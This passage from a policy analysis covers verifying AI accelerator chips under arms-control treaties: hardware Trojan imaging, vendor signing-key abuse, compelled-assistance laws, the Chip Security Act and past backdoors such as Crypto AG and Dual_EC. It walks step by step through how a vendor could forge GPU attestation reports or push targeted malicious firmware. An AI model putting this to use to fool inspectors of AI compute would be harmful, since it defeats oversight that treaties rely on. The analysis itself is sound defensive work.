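| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 | 5 |

The software mistook bright flaws in the 65 nm images for vias, which caused the 5,000 false alarms. The older method worked well on those images, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods.

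The perfect score is weak evidence that the detector would catch a skilled attacker, because the red team in 2023 picked its swaps at random, and a skilled attacker would swap cells that look identical. When Dorschel and colleagues tested the pairs that look most alike, their detector missed a large share of swaps within the five identical pairs at 28 nm, but did much better from the sixth pair on. Poor images therefore explain some of the original misses, but sharper ones would not solve the problem of look-alike cells. The team expects more of these cells at smaller sizes, although it based this on only one chip as advanced as 28 nm.

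Designers can avoid these cells. Dorschel and colleagues redesigned the 28 nm processor without the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs. The chip grew by 0.013 per cent, used 0.022 per cent more power and lost 0.047 per cent on timing. A foundry could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like any cell in the design. A treaty could require a trust anchor to exclude the nine cell types, and inspectors could confirm this from the layout file, which lists every cell.

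Changes to doping are a harder problem. Dorschel and colleagues left these and other changes to the manufacturing process out of their study. They wrote that no practical defence exists against an attacker with unlimited freedom at the foundry. Watching the factory might reduce that freedom. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking the manufacturing equipment to the agreed design, so that making any other chip would require permission from an international representative. An attacker would then have to tamper with several machines unnoticed and get the doctored batches past random sampling.

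Back-side imaging does not show wiring or doping, and electrical tests miss rare triggers. These gaps help explain why Ilhan and colleagues, who surveyed threats from design through manufacture, concluded that no single technique is enough. They also see the industry's secrecy as an obstacle and propose ways to share production data without exposing a firm's secrets. Their scheme would presumably give a treaty's trust anchor the heaviest checks, since one successful attack could undermine every report that inspectors receive.

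### When the designer is the suspect

The experiments above all assume that the designer is honest. Puschner and colleagues treated every stage except manufacture and transport as free of Trojans. Dorschel and colleagues assumed a clean design, which excludes threats from disloyal engineers, corrupted design software and malicious bought-in blocks. This assumption makes sense for a company that designs its own chips and sends the plans to a foreign factory. But if China had to rely on an Nvidia chip, the main suspect would be Nvidia. If Nvidia's engineers had put a Trojan in the layout, even a perfect microscope would only show that the chip matched that layout.

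Imaging would still be useful because, once inspectors know that the silicon matches the layout, any Trojan in the parts they have checked must also be in the layout, where they can look for it at leisure on their own computers. They might still fail to recognise it, a problem that has received much less attention. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they list for verifying AI agreements were getting little or no research as of early 2025. Few people outside arms control need to plan for a government that might direct the designer, the factory, the cloud company and the user all at once. However, Cyberagentur's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a preliminary study for Germany's cybersecurity research agency, has a chapter on cases where both the design house and the foundry are untrusted.

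According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors who distrust the designer need a clean design, a chip that matches it, and a way to stop the designer from misusing its keys. They also can't rely on the vendor's list of approved firmware fingerprints, so the two sides might have to produce their own list by jointly simulating a clean start-up.

Inspectors would also need to check the chip's advertised speed. Some proposed agreements would count how much computing each side does, and a state whose chips were secretly faster than advertised could do more than it was allowed. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a new chip with familiar ones. For a more exact answer, inspectors could use the scanned circuit to work out how much computing the chip does per clock cycle, and measure its clock speed from its electromagnetic emissions.

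Most of this depends on seeing the design. Nvidia could publish it, or show it to inspectors under controlled conditions. It could also load the design onto a secure computer that ran agreed checks without revealing the rest, but both sides would then have to trust that computer, which raises the original problem again. Baker and colleagues think disclosure might harm companies less than it seems, because much of the leading AI chip technology has reportedly been stolen already. Nvidia might reply that theft by one party doesn't justify giving the design to everyone else.

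If the maker refuses to share its design, inspectors are in the same position as an ordinary customer. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) explain in *COVERT* that most detection methods don't work in this position because they need a clean chip for comparison, access to the design, or changes made during design to help with testing. The buyer of a commercial processor has none of these. The problem is common even without a treaty. *COVERT* cites a 2022 estimate that 98 per cent of the microelectronic parts in defence systems are commercial products.

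They get around this by starting with an open-source processor that accepts the same instructions as the suspect one, or similar ones. They look for events that rarely happen inside the open processor, on the theory that an attacker would choose something rare as a trigger. A large language model then writes programs meant to cause each event, and tries again if a program fails. They collected 368 events from one open processor and wrote about 500 programs. On two other processors, the programs set off more than 80 per cent of the possible triggers based on the rarest events.

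Those two processors were also open-source designs, which the team used in place of commercial chips so that it could see what happened inside. The result suggests that a buyer can test a chip quite thoroughly without its plans. It doesn't rule out a Trojan triggered by a secret number, since that number would not appear in the open processor or anything derived from it. It also isn't obvious where inspectors would find an open counterpart for a leading AI chip.

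### What an open design adds

Publishing the design of a trust anchor from the start would avoid the argument over disclosure. Two published designs already exist. OpenTitan is a complete security chip design, managed by the British non-profit lowRISC with support from Google and others. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched in 2022, is a block designed to be built into larger data-centre chips, including GPUs. A relying state could study either with its own engineers and tools, for as long as it liked.

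The Ibex experiment shows why that would not be enough. Ibex is the main processor inside OpenTitan, so anyone can read its source code. But Dorschel and colleagues inserted their Trojan later, in the layout, so reviewers who read every line of the source would not have found it. Open source code therefore makes physical inspection more useful but does not replace it.

The layout may also be harder to disclose than the source code, because foundries supply the standard cells and usually treat their internal details as confidential. Even the layouts released with the research images are anonymised and do not identify the commercial cell libraries. Foundries would have to disclose more to inspectors than they have to academics.

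A block like Caliptra poses a further difficulty because the rest of the chip remains secret. Baker and colleagues warn that the open block could be a decoy, working flawlessly and producing clean reports while a hidden processor next to it did the real work. Inspectors would therefore have to confirm that the chip cannot start or load firmware without the open block, which means examining part of the closed design. This also favours separate monitoring devices, although their makers would still need to show that the AI chip can't bypass them.

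### Proofs, and whether AI makes them cheap

Besides reading a design, engineers can look for a Trojan in it with formal verification. They state a property that the design should have, and software tries to prove that it holds for every possible input. They might require that a private key never affects anything outside the signing circuit except through a signature. A 64-bit trigger would not hide a violation of that rule, because a proof covers all 18 billion billion possible values without trying them one at a time.

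A proof covers only the properties that somebody has thought to state. A circuit could satisfy the rule about private keys and still leak the key gradually through its signatures. The proof also covers only the design's logic, so it doesn't rule out a leak through power use or a change the foundry makes later. Baker and colleagues describe the work as labour-intensive and hard to apply to complicated designs. It therefore suits a small trust anchor much better than a whole AI chip.

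AI is starting to take over some of that labour. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a system that reads a chip's design code and documentation, works out what needs protecting and which threats apply, and has a language model write the properties for formal verification. If this works well, it would help with the weakness just described, since an AI system can suggest far more properties than a small team of engineers has time to think up.

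*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, testing the approach on one module of Nvidia's open-source AI accelerator. The module receives commands and passes them to the rest of the chip. The AI tools listed what needed protecting, described a possible attack and wrote the tests. In simulation, the module accepted all 31 commands it was sent, and the researchers saw it pass on 30 of them, without ever checking whether the sender had permission. That may be harmless if another part of the chip does the checking, and nobody suggests that Nvidia left the check out on purpose. But a deliberate backdoor could look much the same, so a reviewer would want to know that the check is missing.

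The same paper's survey finds AI tools for every step of the process, from deciding what to protect to suggesting repairs. It also warns that language models can make things up, so engineers should confirm the output with simulations and proofs. This is less of a problem in formal verification than elsewhere, because a proof checker will reject a faulty proof. A missing property is a more serious error, because nothing in the process will reveal it.

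The cost of checking a design is very likely falling, since skilled labour is the main expense and AI now does part of it. It is too early to say by how much, because neither the survey nor *ATLAS* gives a figure for the money or time the tools save. A relying state could use AI systems made by its own firms, and a proof checker small enough for its own engineers to audit. For a small open design, the remaining difficulty would then be mostly in checking the silicon. AI cannot prove from the source code what a factory made, and the public imaging tests described here stop at 28 nm.

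## Signing keys, updates and compelled assistance

Even if inspectors could image every transistor of a trust anchor and confirm that it matched an honest design, the maker could still cheat with its signing keys. A signing key is a long number, which vendors usually keep in a locked device that signs files for authorised staff without releasing the key. This protects the key from thieves but does not stop the vendor's own management from misusing it. A dishonest signature looks exactly like an honest one, and making it leaves no trace on any chip.

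### A GPU that does not exist

Imagine a treaty under which Chinese inspectors remotely check an American data centre with 10,000 Nvidia GPUs. The operator wants 1,000 of them for forbidden work, and Nvidia agrees to help:

1. An engineer creates 1,000 new pairs of private and public keys on an ordinary server.
2. Nvidia signs a certificate for each public key, giving it the serial number of one of the 1,000 real GPUs.
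3. The inspectors send every GPU a random number, which its report must include so that nobody can reuse an old report.
4. The operator's network diverts the requests for those 1,000 GPUs to the server. The server copies the approved measurement records, adds the random number and signs the result with one of the new private keys.

The reports pass every check in the inspectors' software, while the real GPUs run whatever the operator likes.

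Destructive sampling would find nothing, because the real chips are exactly as designed. A visiting inspector could do better by reading the public key from one of the real GPUs and comparing it with the key in the remote reports. But if Nvidia had kept copies of the original private keys when the factory installed them, it would not need new certificates, and the two public keys would match.

Web browsers deal with a similar problem by rejecting website certificates that do not appear in searchable public logs, which nobody can edit undetected. A log of GPU certificates would reveal a second certificate for the same serial number, but not a copied private key. To prevent copying, each chip would have to generate its own key internally, and inspectors would have to check the circuit that generates it.

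### An update for one customer

A vendor could use firmware signing against a host as well. Suppose a laboratory in a rival state runs 5,000 American GPUs, and the US government wants the weights of its new model. The vendor prepares its usual security update and a second version that weakens the encryption on data leaving the GPU, then signs both. Its download server sends the second version to the laboratory and the first to everyone else. Secure boot accepts either version because both signatures are valid.

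The altered firmware has a different hash, so an attestation would expose it unless the vendor also added that hash to the approved list it sends the laboratory. Even then, the laboratory might notice by comparing hashes with another customer. To keep the hashes identical, the vendor could send every customer the same file, with a few lines of code that act only on chips whose serial numbers are in a hidden list. Somebody might take the file apart and find the list, though vendors often encrypt firmware, which makes that harder.

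A signing key is much more flexible than a hardware Trojan, which someone has to plant before anyone knows where the chip will end up. The vendor can wait for a crisis, send a malicious update to one customer, and remove the evidence with the next update. An inspection at delivery can't check an update that arrives three years later.

The laboratory could refuse updates, but then known flaws would remain unfixed, and chips with the expiring firmware that Petrie and colleagues suggest would eventually stop working. A public log of signed firmware would be a better defence, especially with a waiting period for outsiders to study each version before any chip accepted it. Two states could also split the signing key so that neither could approve an update alone. The state whose firms make the chips has reason for distrust too, since whoever physically holds a chip may be able to extract its keys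 and forge its reports.

### What American law can order

In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write a version of the iPhone's software that would allow unlimited passcode guesses and work on only one phone, and to sign it so that the phone would accept it. The phone belonged to the employer of one of the San Bernardino attackers, and the FBI had the phone but not its passcode.

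The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. The act isn't limited to any type of firm. In 1977 the Supreme Court held that a court could use it to make a telephone company help with an investigation, provided the burden was reasonable. To get such an order, the government needs an underlying case, such as a search warrant. A judge can seal the order, but the recipient can contest it in the ordinary courts, as Apple did publicly. Apple argued that Congress had never given courts the power to make a firm write software against its own security. Two weeks after the California order, a judge in Brooklyn accepted a similar argument in a drug case. The government then found another way into the California phone and dropped its request, so no higher court ruled on the question. During the dispute, the Justice Department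 suggested that Apple could instead hand over its source code and signing key.

In 2013 the FBI wanted data about Edward Snowden, a customer of the small email company Lavabit. A court ordered Lavabit's owner to hand over the private keys that protected every customer's traffic, and forbade him to talk about it. When he stalled, the court fined him $5,000 a day. He gave up the keys and closed the service. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014 but did not decide whether the government may demand such keys, because he had raised his main objections too late.

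Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008, lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify what kinds of information they want, for up to a year at a time. A special court reviews the certification and the rules for choosing targets, but not the individual targets. The government can then direct an "electronic communication service provider" to give all the information, facilities or assistance needed for the collection, and to keep it secret. The firm receives payment and protection from lawsuits. It can challenge the directive before the special court and appeal, though largely in secret. Yahoo challenged a directive under a predecessor law and lost in 2008, but its identity was not made public until 2013.

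The special court ruled in 2022 that an unnamed company was not a provider under section 702, and its appeals court agreed the next year. Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the definition to include any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or might do so, with exceptions for homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities. The Justice Department promised in a letter to apply the new wording only to the type of company in that case, but the statute contains no such limit. The same act renewed section 702 for only two years.

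National security letters matter less here because the FBI can use them only to obtain records, such as a customer's name and billing history, and not to make anyone sign firmware. The FBI can send one to a communications company, a bank or a credit agency without a judge's approval, and can usually forbid the recipient to reveal it. The recipient can consult a lawyer and ask a court to review the letter or the secrecy requirement.

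### British notices

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice. The notice requires the operator to build and maintain the ability to help with later warrants, including warrants for hacking equipment. It can also require the operator to remove encryption that the operator itself applied. A senior judge must approve the notice, and the minister must consider its cost and technical feasibility. The operator needs permission to reveal that the notice exists. It can ask the minister to review the notice, with advice from a technical board and a judge. Since a 2024 amendment, it must not make changes during the review that would weaken its existing ability to help. The definition of an operator includes foreign companies with British users.

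Apple received such a notice in January 2025, according to the *Washington Post*. It reportedly covered users worldwide and required Apple to provide access to encrypted backups for which only the user held the keys. Apple could not confirm this, but it stopped offering the feature in Britain and repeated that it had never built a backdoor and never would. In April the Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected the government's attempt to keep secret even the bare details of Apple's legal challenge. America's director of national intelligence said in August that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but in October the *Financial Times* reported a new notice limited to British users.

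The dispute is relevant to the supply chain because Britain, which doesn't make the iPhone, used its power over a market to put pressure on a firm whose keys were in another country. A relying state may therefore have to worry about other governments as well as the maker state's.

### China's National Intelligence Law

China's law is broader and much less detailed. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep any secrets they learn from it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help, though the Chinese verb can mean either "request" or "demand", and English translations differ. Obstructing intelligence work can lead to 15 days' detention or a criminal charge. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and lawful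 interests, and people can report abuses to higher authorities, but the law creates no procedure for challenging an order before an independent court.

Lawyers disagree about what Chinese law permits. Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm engaged by Huawei, told American regulators in a 2018 opinion that the law does not let the government order a manufacturer to plant a backdoor. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the written limits matter little if no court will enforce them against the state. The law's vagueness strengthens his argument, because a firm that wanted to refuse would find little in the statute to rely on.

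Another Chinese rule reduces the need to plant faults. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report newly discovered security flaws to the industry ministry within two days. If the ministry shared a flaw with the intelligence services before the maker fixed it, the services could exploit it until it was fixed.

### Which firms the laws could reach

No published ruling applies these powers to an AI chip, so the table below gives the more plausible readings of the texts.

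| Power | Chip designer | Foundry | Holder of signing keys | Likeliest use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA section 702 | Only if it also runs a suitable service | Unlikely | Plausible if it runs update or attestation services | Spying |
| National security letters | Records at most | Unlikely | Records at most | Identifying customers |
| All Writs Act | Possible with an underlying case | Possible for a plant in the United States | Possible, as the order to Apple suggests | Opening a particular device |
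| British capability notice | Only if it counts as an operator | Unlikely | Plausible if it counts as an operator | Spying |
| Chinese intelligence law | Yes | Yes, for a plant in China | Yes | Spying, shutdown or false reports |

Selling chips doesn't obviously make Nvidia a communications provider. But Nvidia also runs the online services that check certificates and supply approved hashes. The more it does for customers after a sale, the easier it is to call it a service provider with access to their equipment. Arm, the British firm whose processor designs Nvidia uses in some of its CPUs, fits the British definition less well because it mainly licenses designs.

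The American powers are mostly powers to obtain information. Section 702 might support an order to sign firmware that leaked a foreign ministry's messages. It is much less likely to support an order that Nvidia lie to treaty inspectors about what an American data centre was running, since that wouldn't collect anyone's communications. The written law therefore gives a host more reason to fear spying than it gives an inspector to fear false reports. To shut down chips abroad, the government could openly use export controls to stop a vendor sending updates to a foreign customer, which might be enough if the chips' firmware expires.

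### The Chip Security Act

Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require ways of checking that exported AI chips have not been smuggled to places such as China. It was not yet law on 4 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March by 42 votes to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of its sponsor, Rep. Bill Huizenga. Congressional leaders then agreed to add it to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave his approval on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law, but the final text had not yet appeared.

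The wording has changed a good deal since Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Huizenga's later versions are the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft, and the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered for the current defence bill.

| Version | Location checks | Kill switches |
|---|---|---|
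| Senate bill, May 2025 | Every covered chip must have them before export, starting within 180 days | No clause. Commerce must study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips |
| House draft, August 2025 | Required within a year, but site audits or company certifications can count | Nothing requires Commerce to mandate one |
| House amendment, June 2026 | Commerce must require a way to verify whether a chip has been diverted, within a year. Audits, company attestations and electronic checks can all count | Nothing directs Commerce to mandate one |

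The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), describes the committee's version in similar terms, with on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers as possible methods. The office expects the work to need ten more Commerce staff, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031.

Electronic checks would use the chip's own signing key. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance is

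distance ≤ 200 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2.

A reply within 0.8 milliseconds means the chip is at most 80 kilometres (about 50 miles) away. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports critics' concern that smugglers could fool such checks with relays or artificial delays. An artificial delay can only make a chip look further from the server, so it wouldn't make a chip in Beijing appear to be in Singapore. A stolen or copied key would make it appear to be there, because a computer near the Singapore server could use the key to sign the reply.

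### Nvidia's objection and the two readings of the bill

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, said in 2025 that the company's chips have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware and should not have them. He compared proposals for built-in controls with the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the American government promoted in the 1990s. The government would have had access to its keys. Reber argued that any such feature would give attackers something to exploit and damage trust in American technology. CSIS also worries about trust. It notes that foreign firms sold alternatives to the Clipper chip on the promise of privacy, and thinks chipmakers in Europe and Israel could do the same now.

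The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, defends the bill in *The Chip Security Act*. It answers that a location check measures only a signal's travel time and could not disable a chip or reveal what the chip was computing. The group adds that companies would hold the location data and report to the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It also says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

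The texts do not support that last claim. The June amendment says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a feature such as a kill switch. That wording does not ban such features, and another clause preserves the Secretary's enforcement powers under every other law. The amendment also lets Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of each covered chip, which is a larger government role than the Action Fund describes. CSIS also overstates the limits when it describes the draft as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process. The bill Cotton introduced contains no such prohibition.

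Other parts of the amendment would also interest a suspicious government. Commerce could require different security measures for different regions and even different companies. It could later require improved measures, after a review that covers ways to prevent unauthorised use. It could also put part of its report to Congress in a classified annex. Foundries are exempt unless they also design the chips. The requirements do not cover chips inside the United States, so the act would do little to ease or worsen an inspector's worries about false reports from an American data centre.

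Durdu makes less of these distinctions in *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, a commentary for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. She treats location tracking, licence locks and usage monitoring as signs of the same danger, that Washington could use the hardware to watch foreign users or switch off their systems. She connects the bill with the H20 affair, in which Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. The article is her own opinion, not Beijing's official position. She would accept trackers in shipments as an alternative, because they enforce export rules without changing the chip.

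Durdu overstates what the bill would put into a chip, since the later versions don't require new hardware. The Action Fund's main technical point is that a software update could add location checks to existing chips, and CSIS reports an estimate of under $1 million for the firmware. This is less reassuring to a relying state than supporters might expect, because if Nvidia can add location checks so cheaply after a sale, it can add harmful functions the same way.

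### How much a promise is worth abroad

Firms have resisted government demands for help. Apple fought the FBI in public, and another company persuaded America's secret surveillance court that it did not have to help. When Britain made its demand, Apple withdrew a product. These cases suggest that a government ordering a large firm to betray its customers would risk a lawsuit or a leak. Nvidia also has a strong commercial reason to refuse, since buyers everywhere would have reason to leave if it were caught complying.

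Each of these protections is weaker for a rival. American law limits surveillance of Americans far more than surveillance of foreigners, and section 702 exists to target foreigners abroad. Nvidia would also have less to lose from angering Beijing than it once did, because its business in China has shrunk. Faisal reports that the company still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, but has told investors to expect no revenue from China. A scandal would still drive away customers elsewhere.

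The number of people who would have to keep the secret matters too. Baker and colleagues observe that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Many engineers might handle a circuit containing a Trojan before it reaches the factory, but an altered update might need approval from only a few people with access to the signing system.

A government can also put pressure on a firm without issuing an order. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee to answer questions about chip smuggling. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, quotes Scott as saying in his opening statement, "Allegiance to this country is not negotiable." Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that President Trump had telephoned Huang twice during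 Huang's brief absence from the job, and that Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. None of this involved a request for a backdoor, but a firm whose leadership, exports and legal exposure all depend on the government's goodwill has reasons to do the government a favour.

Nvidia had moved some way towards the bill before Congress passed it. On 30 November it announced expanded national security programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). According to Faisal, it will require neoclouds (smaller companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to install software that can track processors for American government audits. The timing suggests that political pressure played a part, though Nvidia also had its own reasons to stop smuggling. The measure shows that Nvidia will accept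 government priorities without a statute, but because it was public, it is weak evidence that Nvidia would secretly deceive customers.

Nvidia's statements about its own technology have also been hard for outsiders to interpret. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in *MIT Technology Review* in which Congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had told him they could "of course" implement the bill's tracking measures. They never put this in writing. Nvidia's trade association had publicly called the same measures potentially infeasible, and a foreign government would have heard only that.

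A denial is weak evidence for a simpler reason, which is that an honest firm and a firm under a secret order would both issue one. Suppose a relying state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a vendor is under such an order. Suppose also that 95 per cent of honest vendors would deny having a backdoor, and 90 per cent of compelled ones would. After hearing a denial, the state should put the chance at

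(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 9.5 per cent.

The denial has barely changed anything. Now suppose the vendor lets foreign inspectors examine all its firmware source code and its complete signing records. If 60 per cent of honest vendors would agree to that but only 10 per cent of compelled ones, the chance falls to

(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 1.8 per cent.

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why Apple's withdrawal of a feature in Britain was more informative than its statement about backdoors. A company that had quietly complied would have had no reason to withdraw the feature.

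Statutory bans are somewhat better than vendor promises. A clear ban on compelled backdoors would give a firm's lawyers grounds to refuse, and would protect an engineer who reported an illegal order. Repealing it would normally take a public vote, so the relying state would have warning. To be effective, the ban would have to cover intelligence agencies as well as the Commerce Department and leave no room for another law to override it, and the kill-switch clause in the Chip Security Act does neither.

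Even friendly governments have found American legal assurances hard to accept. The European Union's highest court struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, and the second ruling relied partly on the breadth of section 702. The European Commission accepted a third arrangement in 2023, after an American executive order created a body to hear Europeans' complaints. So foreign governments can accept legal promises, but these were allies who already shared intelligence, and their dispute was about privacy. A rival deciding whether to rely on a chip for its security would want more, and China has no access to that complaints body.

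A firm can make its promises more credible by giving up the ability to break them. Apple did this when it designed backups it could not open. Britain responded by ordering Apple to restore its access, and a government could give a similar order to any vendor that still signs its customers' updates.

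## What states have done with their firms' technology, and how rivals reacted

A relying state will want to know what governments have done with their suppliers, as well as what the law lets a government demand of a firm. The two best-documented cases involve encryption and mainly implicate the United States.

### A Swiss company with hidden owners

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican, for their diplomats, soldiers and spies to use. None of these customers knew that the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, owned the company and had weakened the machines. The *Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF broke the story in February 2020. The *Post*'s article, which the Daily Herald ran as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies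 and adversaries*, draws on a CIA history from 2004 and a BND oral history from 2008.

American control grew gradually. In 1951 the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed with the American codebreaker William Friedman to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved, and older, weaker ones to everyone else. The CIA later paid him to keep to the deal. In 1967 the company launched an electronic model whose inner workings the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. Crypto Museum, which advised the journalists on technical matters, dates the joint ownership to 12 June 1970, when the CIA and the BND each bought half. They paid about $5.75 million. The CIA became the sole owner on 30 June 1994 and sold off the company's assets in 2018.

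The weakness was in the mathematics. The electronic machines scrambled a message with a stream of characters that looked random, but the NSA's design made the stream repeat often enough for its codebreakers to find the pattern. This sometimes cut months of work to seconds. The codebreakers still had to intercept the messages, but the machines never had to send anything to Washington. In the 1980s Crypto machines accounted for about 40 per cent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded.

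Crypto AG was based in neutral Switzerland, so a customer who judged it by its home state would have worried about the wrong government. Inspecting a friendly country's machine would not have helped either, because the company made secure versions for friendly governments and rigged ones for the rest. The governments that got rigged machines included some American allies. According to the Daily Herald, the CIA's willingness to spy on NATO members such as Italy and Turkey startled the Germans.

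Very few people had to keep the secret. After the purchase, only one member of the company's new board knew about the CIA, and most of the engineers and salesmen didn't. In 1992 Iran arrested a salesman who didn't know that his machines were rigged. The arrest brought a lot of bad publicity, and the BND soon decided the risk of exposure was too high and sold its share. The CIA carried on for more than two decades, and some governments were still using the machines in 2020.

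The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's encryption machines because they correctly suspected that the company had ties to the West. This protected their own messages, though a CIA history suggests that American spies learned a good deal by reading what other countries wrote about their dealings with Moscow and Beijing.

### A random-number generator with a possible master key

Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had designed. The generator uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be multiplied by whole numbers.

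In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number s. It multiplies s by Q to get its output, and s by P to get its next secret number. Now suppose someone knows a number d for which P = d × Q. That person can multiply the output by d:

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

The result is the generator's next secret, which determines everything it produces afterwards. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find d by dividing P by Q. If Q is 5 and P is 35, d is 7. Nobody knows a practical way to do that division with points on a large elliptic curve. But whoever picks the two points can choose d first, calculate P or Q from it, and later use d to predict the generator's output.

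In 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator recommended by the US standards agency NIST, could contain a backdoor. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the NSA had deliberately built one in. NIST then withdrew its recommendation.

By then the generator was already inside firewalls made by Juniper Networks, an American firm whose customers included the US government. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs the history from dozens of versions of Juniper's software. Juniper added Dual_EC in October 2008 with its own Q. It later assured customers that a second generator scrambled the output, but a programming fault kept that generator from ever running. The firewall sends a random number unencrypted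 at the start of each connection, and the 2008 release also lengthened this number from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes of output, so the old length would have blocked the attack. The new length left only 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can easily try. An accredited laboratory had certified the product without noticing any of this.

In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with a different one. Anyone who knew the matching d could then decrypt connections through Juniper's firewalls. Juniper found the change in an internal code review and announced it in December 2015. To confirm the attack, Checkoway and colleagues bought one of the firewalls, installed a Q for which they knew d, and decrypted three kinds of connection from recorded traffic.

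Much of the story remains uncertain.

| Event | Established | Inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG, 1970–2018 | The CIA and BND owned the firm and sold weakened machines. Neither government disputed the documents | How much the operation achieved, since the main accounts come from the agencies that ran it |
| The Dual_EC standard, 2006 | The NSA designed it, and whoever chose the points could have kept a master key | That the NSA did keep one, which the leaked documents make likely |
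| Juniper's adoption, 2008 | Juniper's release exposed the generator's raw output | Why Juniper chose Dual_EC, and whether anyone knew the d for its Q |
| The change at Juniper, 2012 | Someone replaced Q in Juniper's source code | Who did it |

In 2021, Bloomberg News reported that Juniper had adopted Dual_EC at the Pentagon's insistence, and that a hacking group linked to the Chinese government had changed Q. If so, China took over an access route that the United States had created. Whoever the intruders were, they had little to do, because Juniper had already built everything except their value of Q. This gives a maker state good reason to be wary of backdoors in its own firms' products.

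No test of the firewall's behaviour would have revealed the switch, because the output looked equally random with either Q. But Shumow and Ferguson needed only a year to see from the published standard that a master key was possible, although they could not show that anyone had one. Designers can remove that doubt by calculating such constants from a public formula that leaves them no choice. The international design review that Aarne and Petrie propose, with a reason for every design decision, would presumably require such a formula.

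### Huawei under British inspection

Britain has come closest to relying on a rival's equipment under inspection. Its phone companies bought heavily from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm. In November 2010, under an agreement with the British government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to inspect its equipment. Huawei owned the centre, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, directed its work. From 2014, a board led by the NCSC's chief executive, with a Huawei executive as deputy, supervised HCSEC.

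The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) explains how the centre worked. It had about 40 staff, with the same security clearance as intelligence officers. Huawei gave them source code and equipment, which they searched for flaws with their own tools and tested in replicas of British phone networks. They aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. An outside auditor checked each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering. The staff normally told the NCSC, the phone companies and Huawei about a flaw at the same time, but could delay giving Huawei the details if the flaw threatened the whole country, as they did once in 2019.

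Reading source code is useful only if the network runs that code, as Thompson's compiler showed. HCSEC therefore tried to rebuild Huawei's products from source and compare the results with the software Huawei had delivered. It accepted differences that could be explained. Even this was very hard, because Huawei's engineers had used outdated tools, some of which gave different results from the same input, on machines cluttered with leftovers from earlier builds. HCSEC often could not recreate these conditions.

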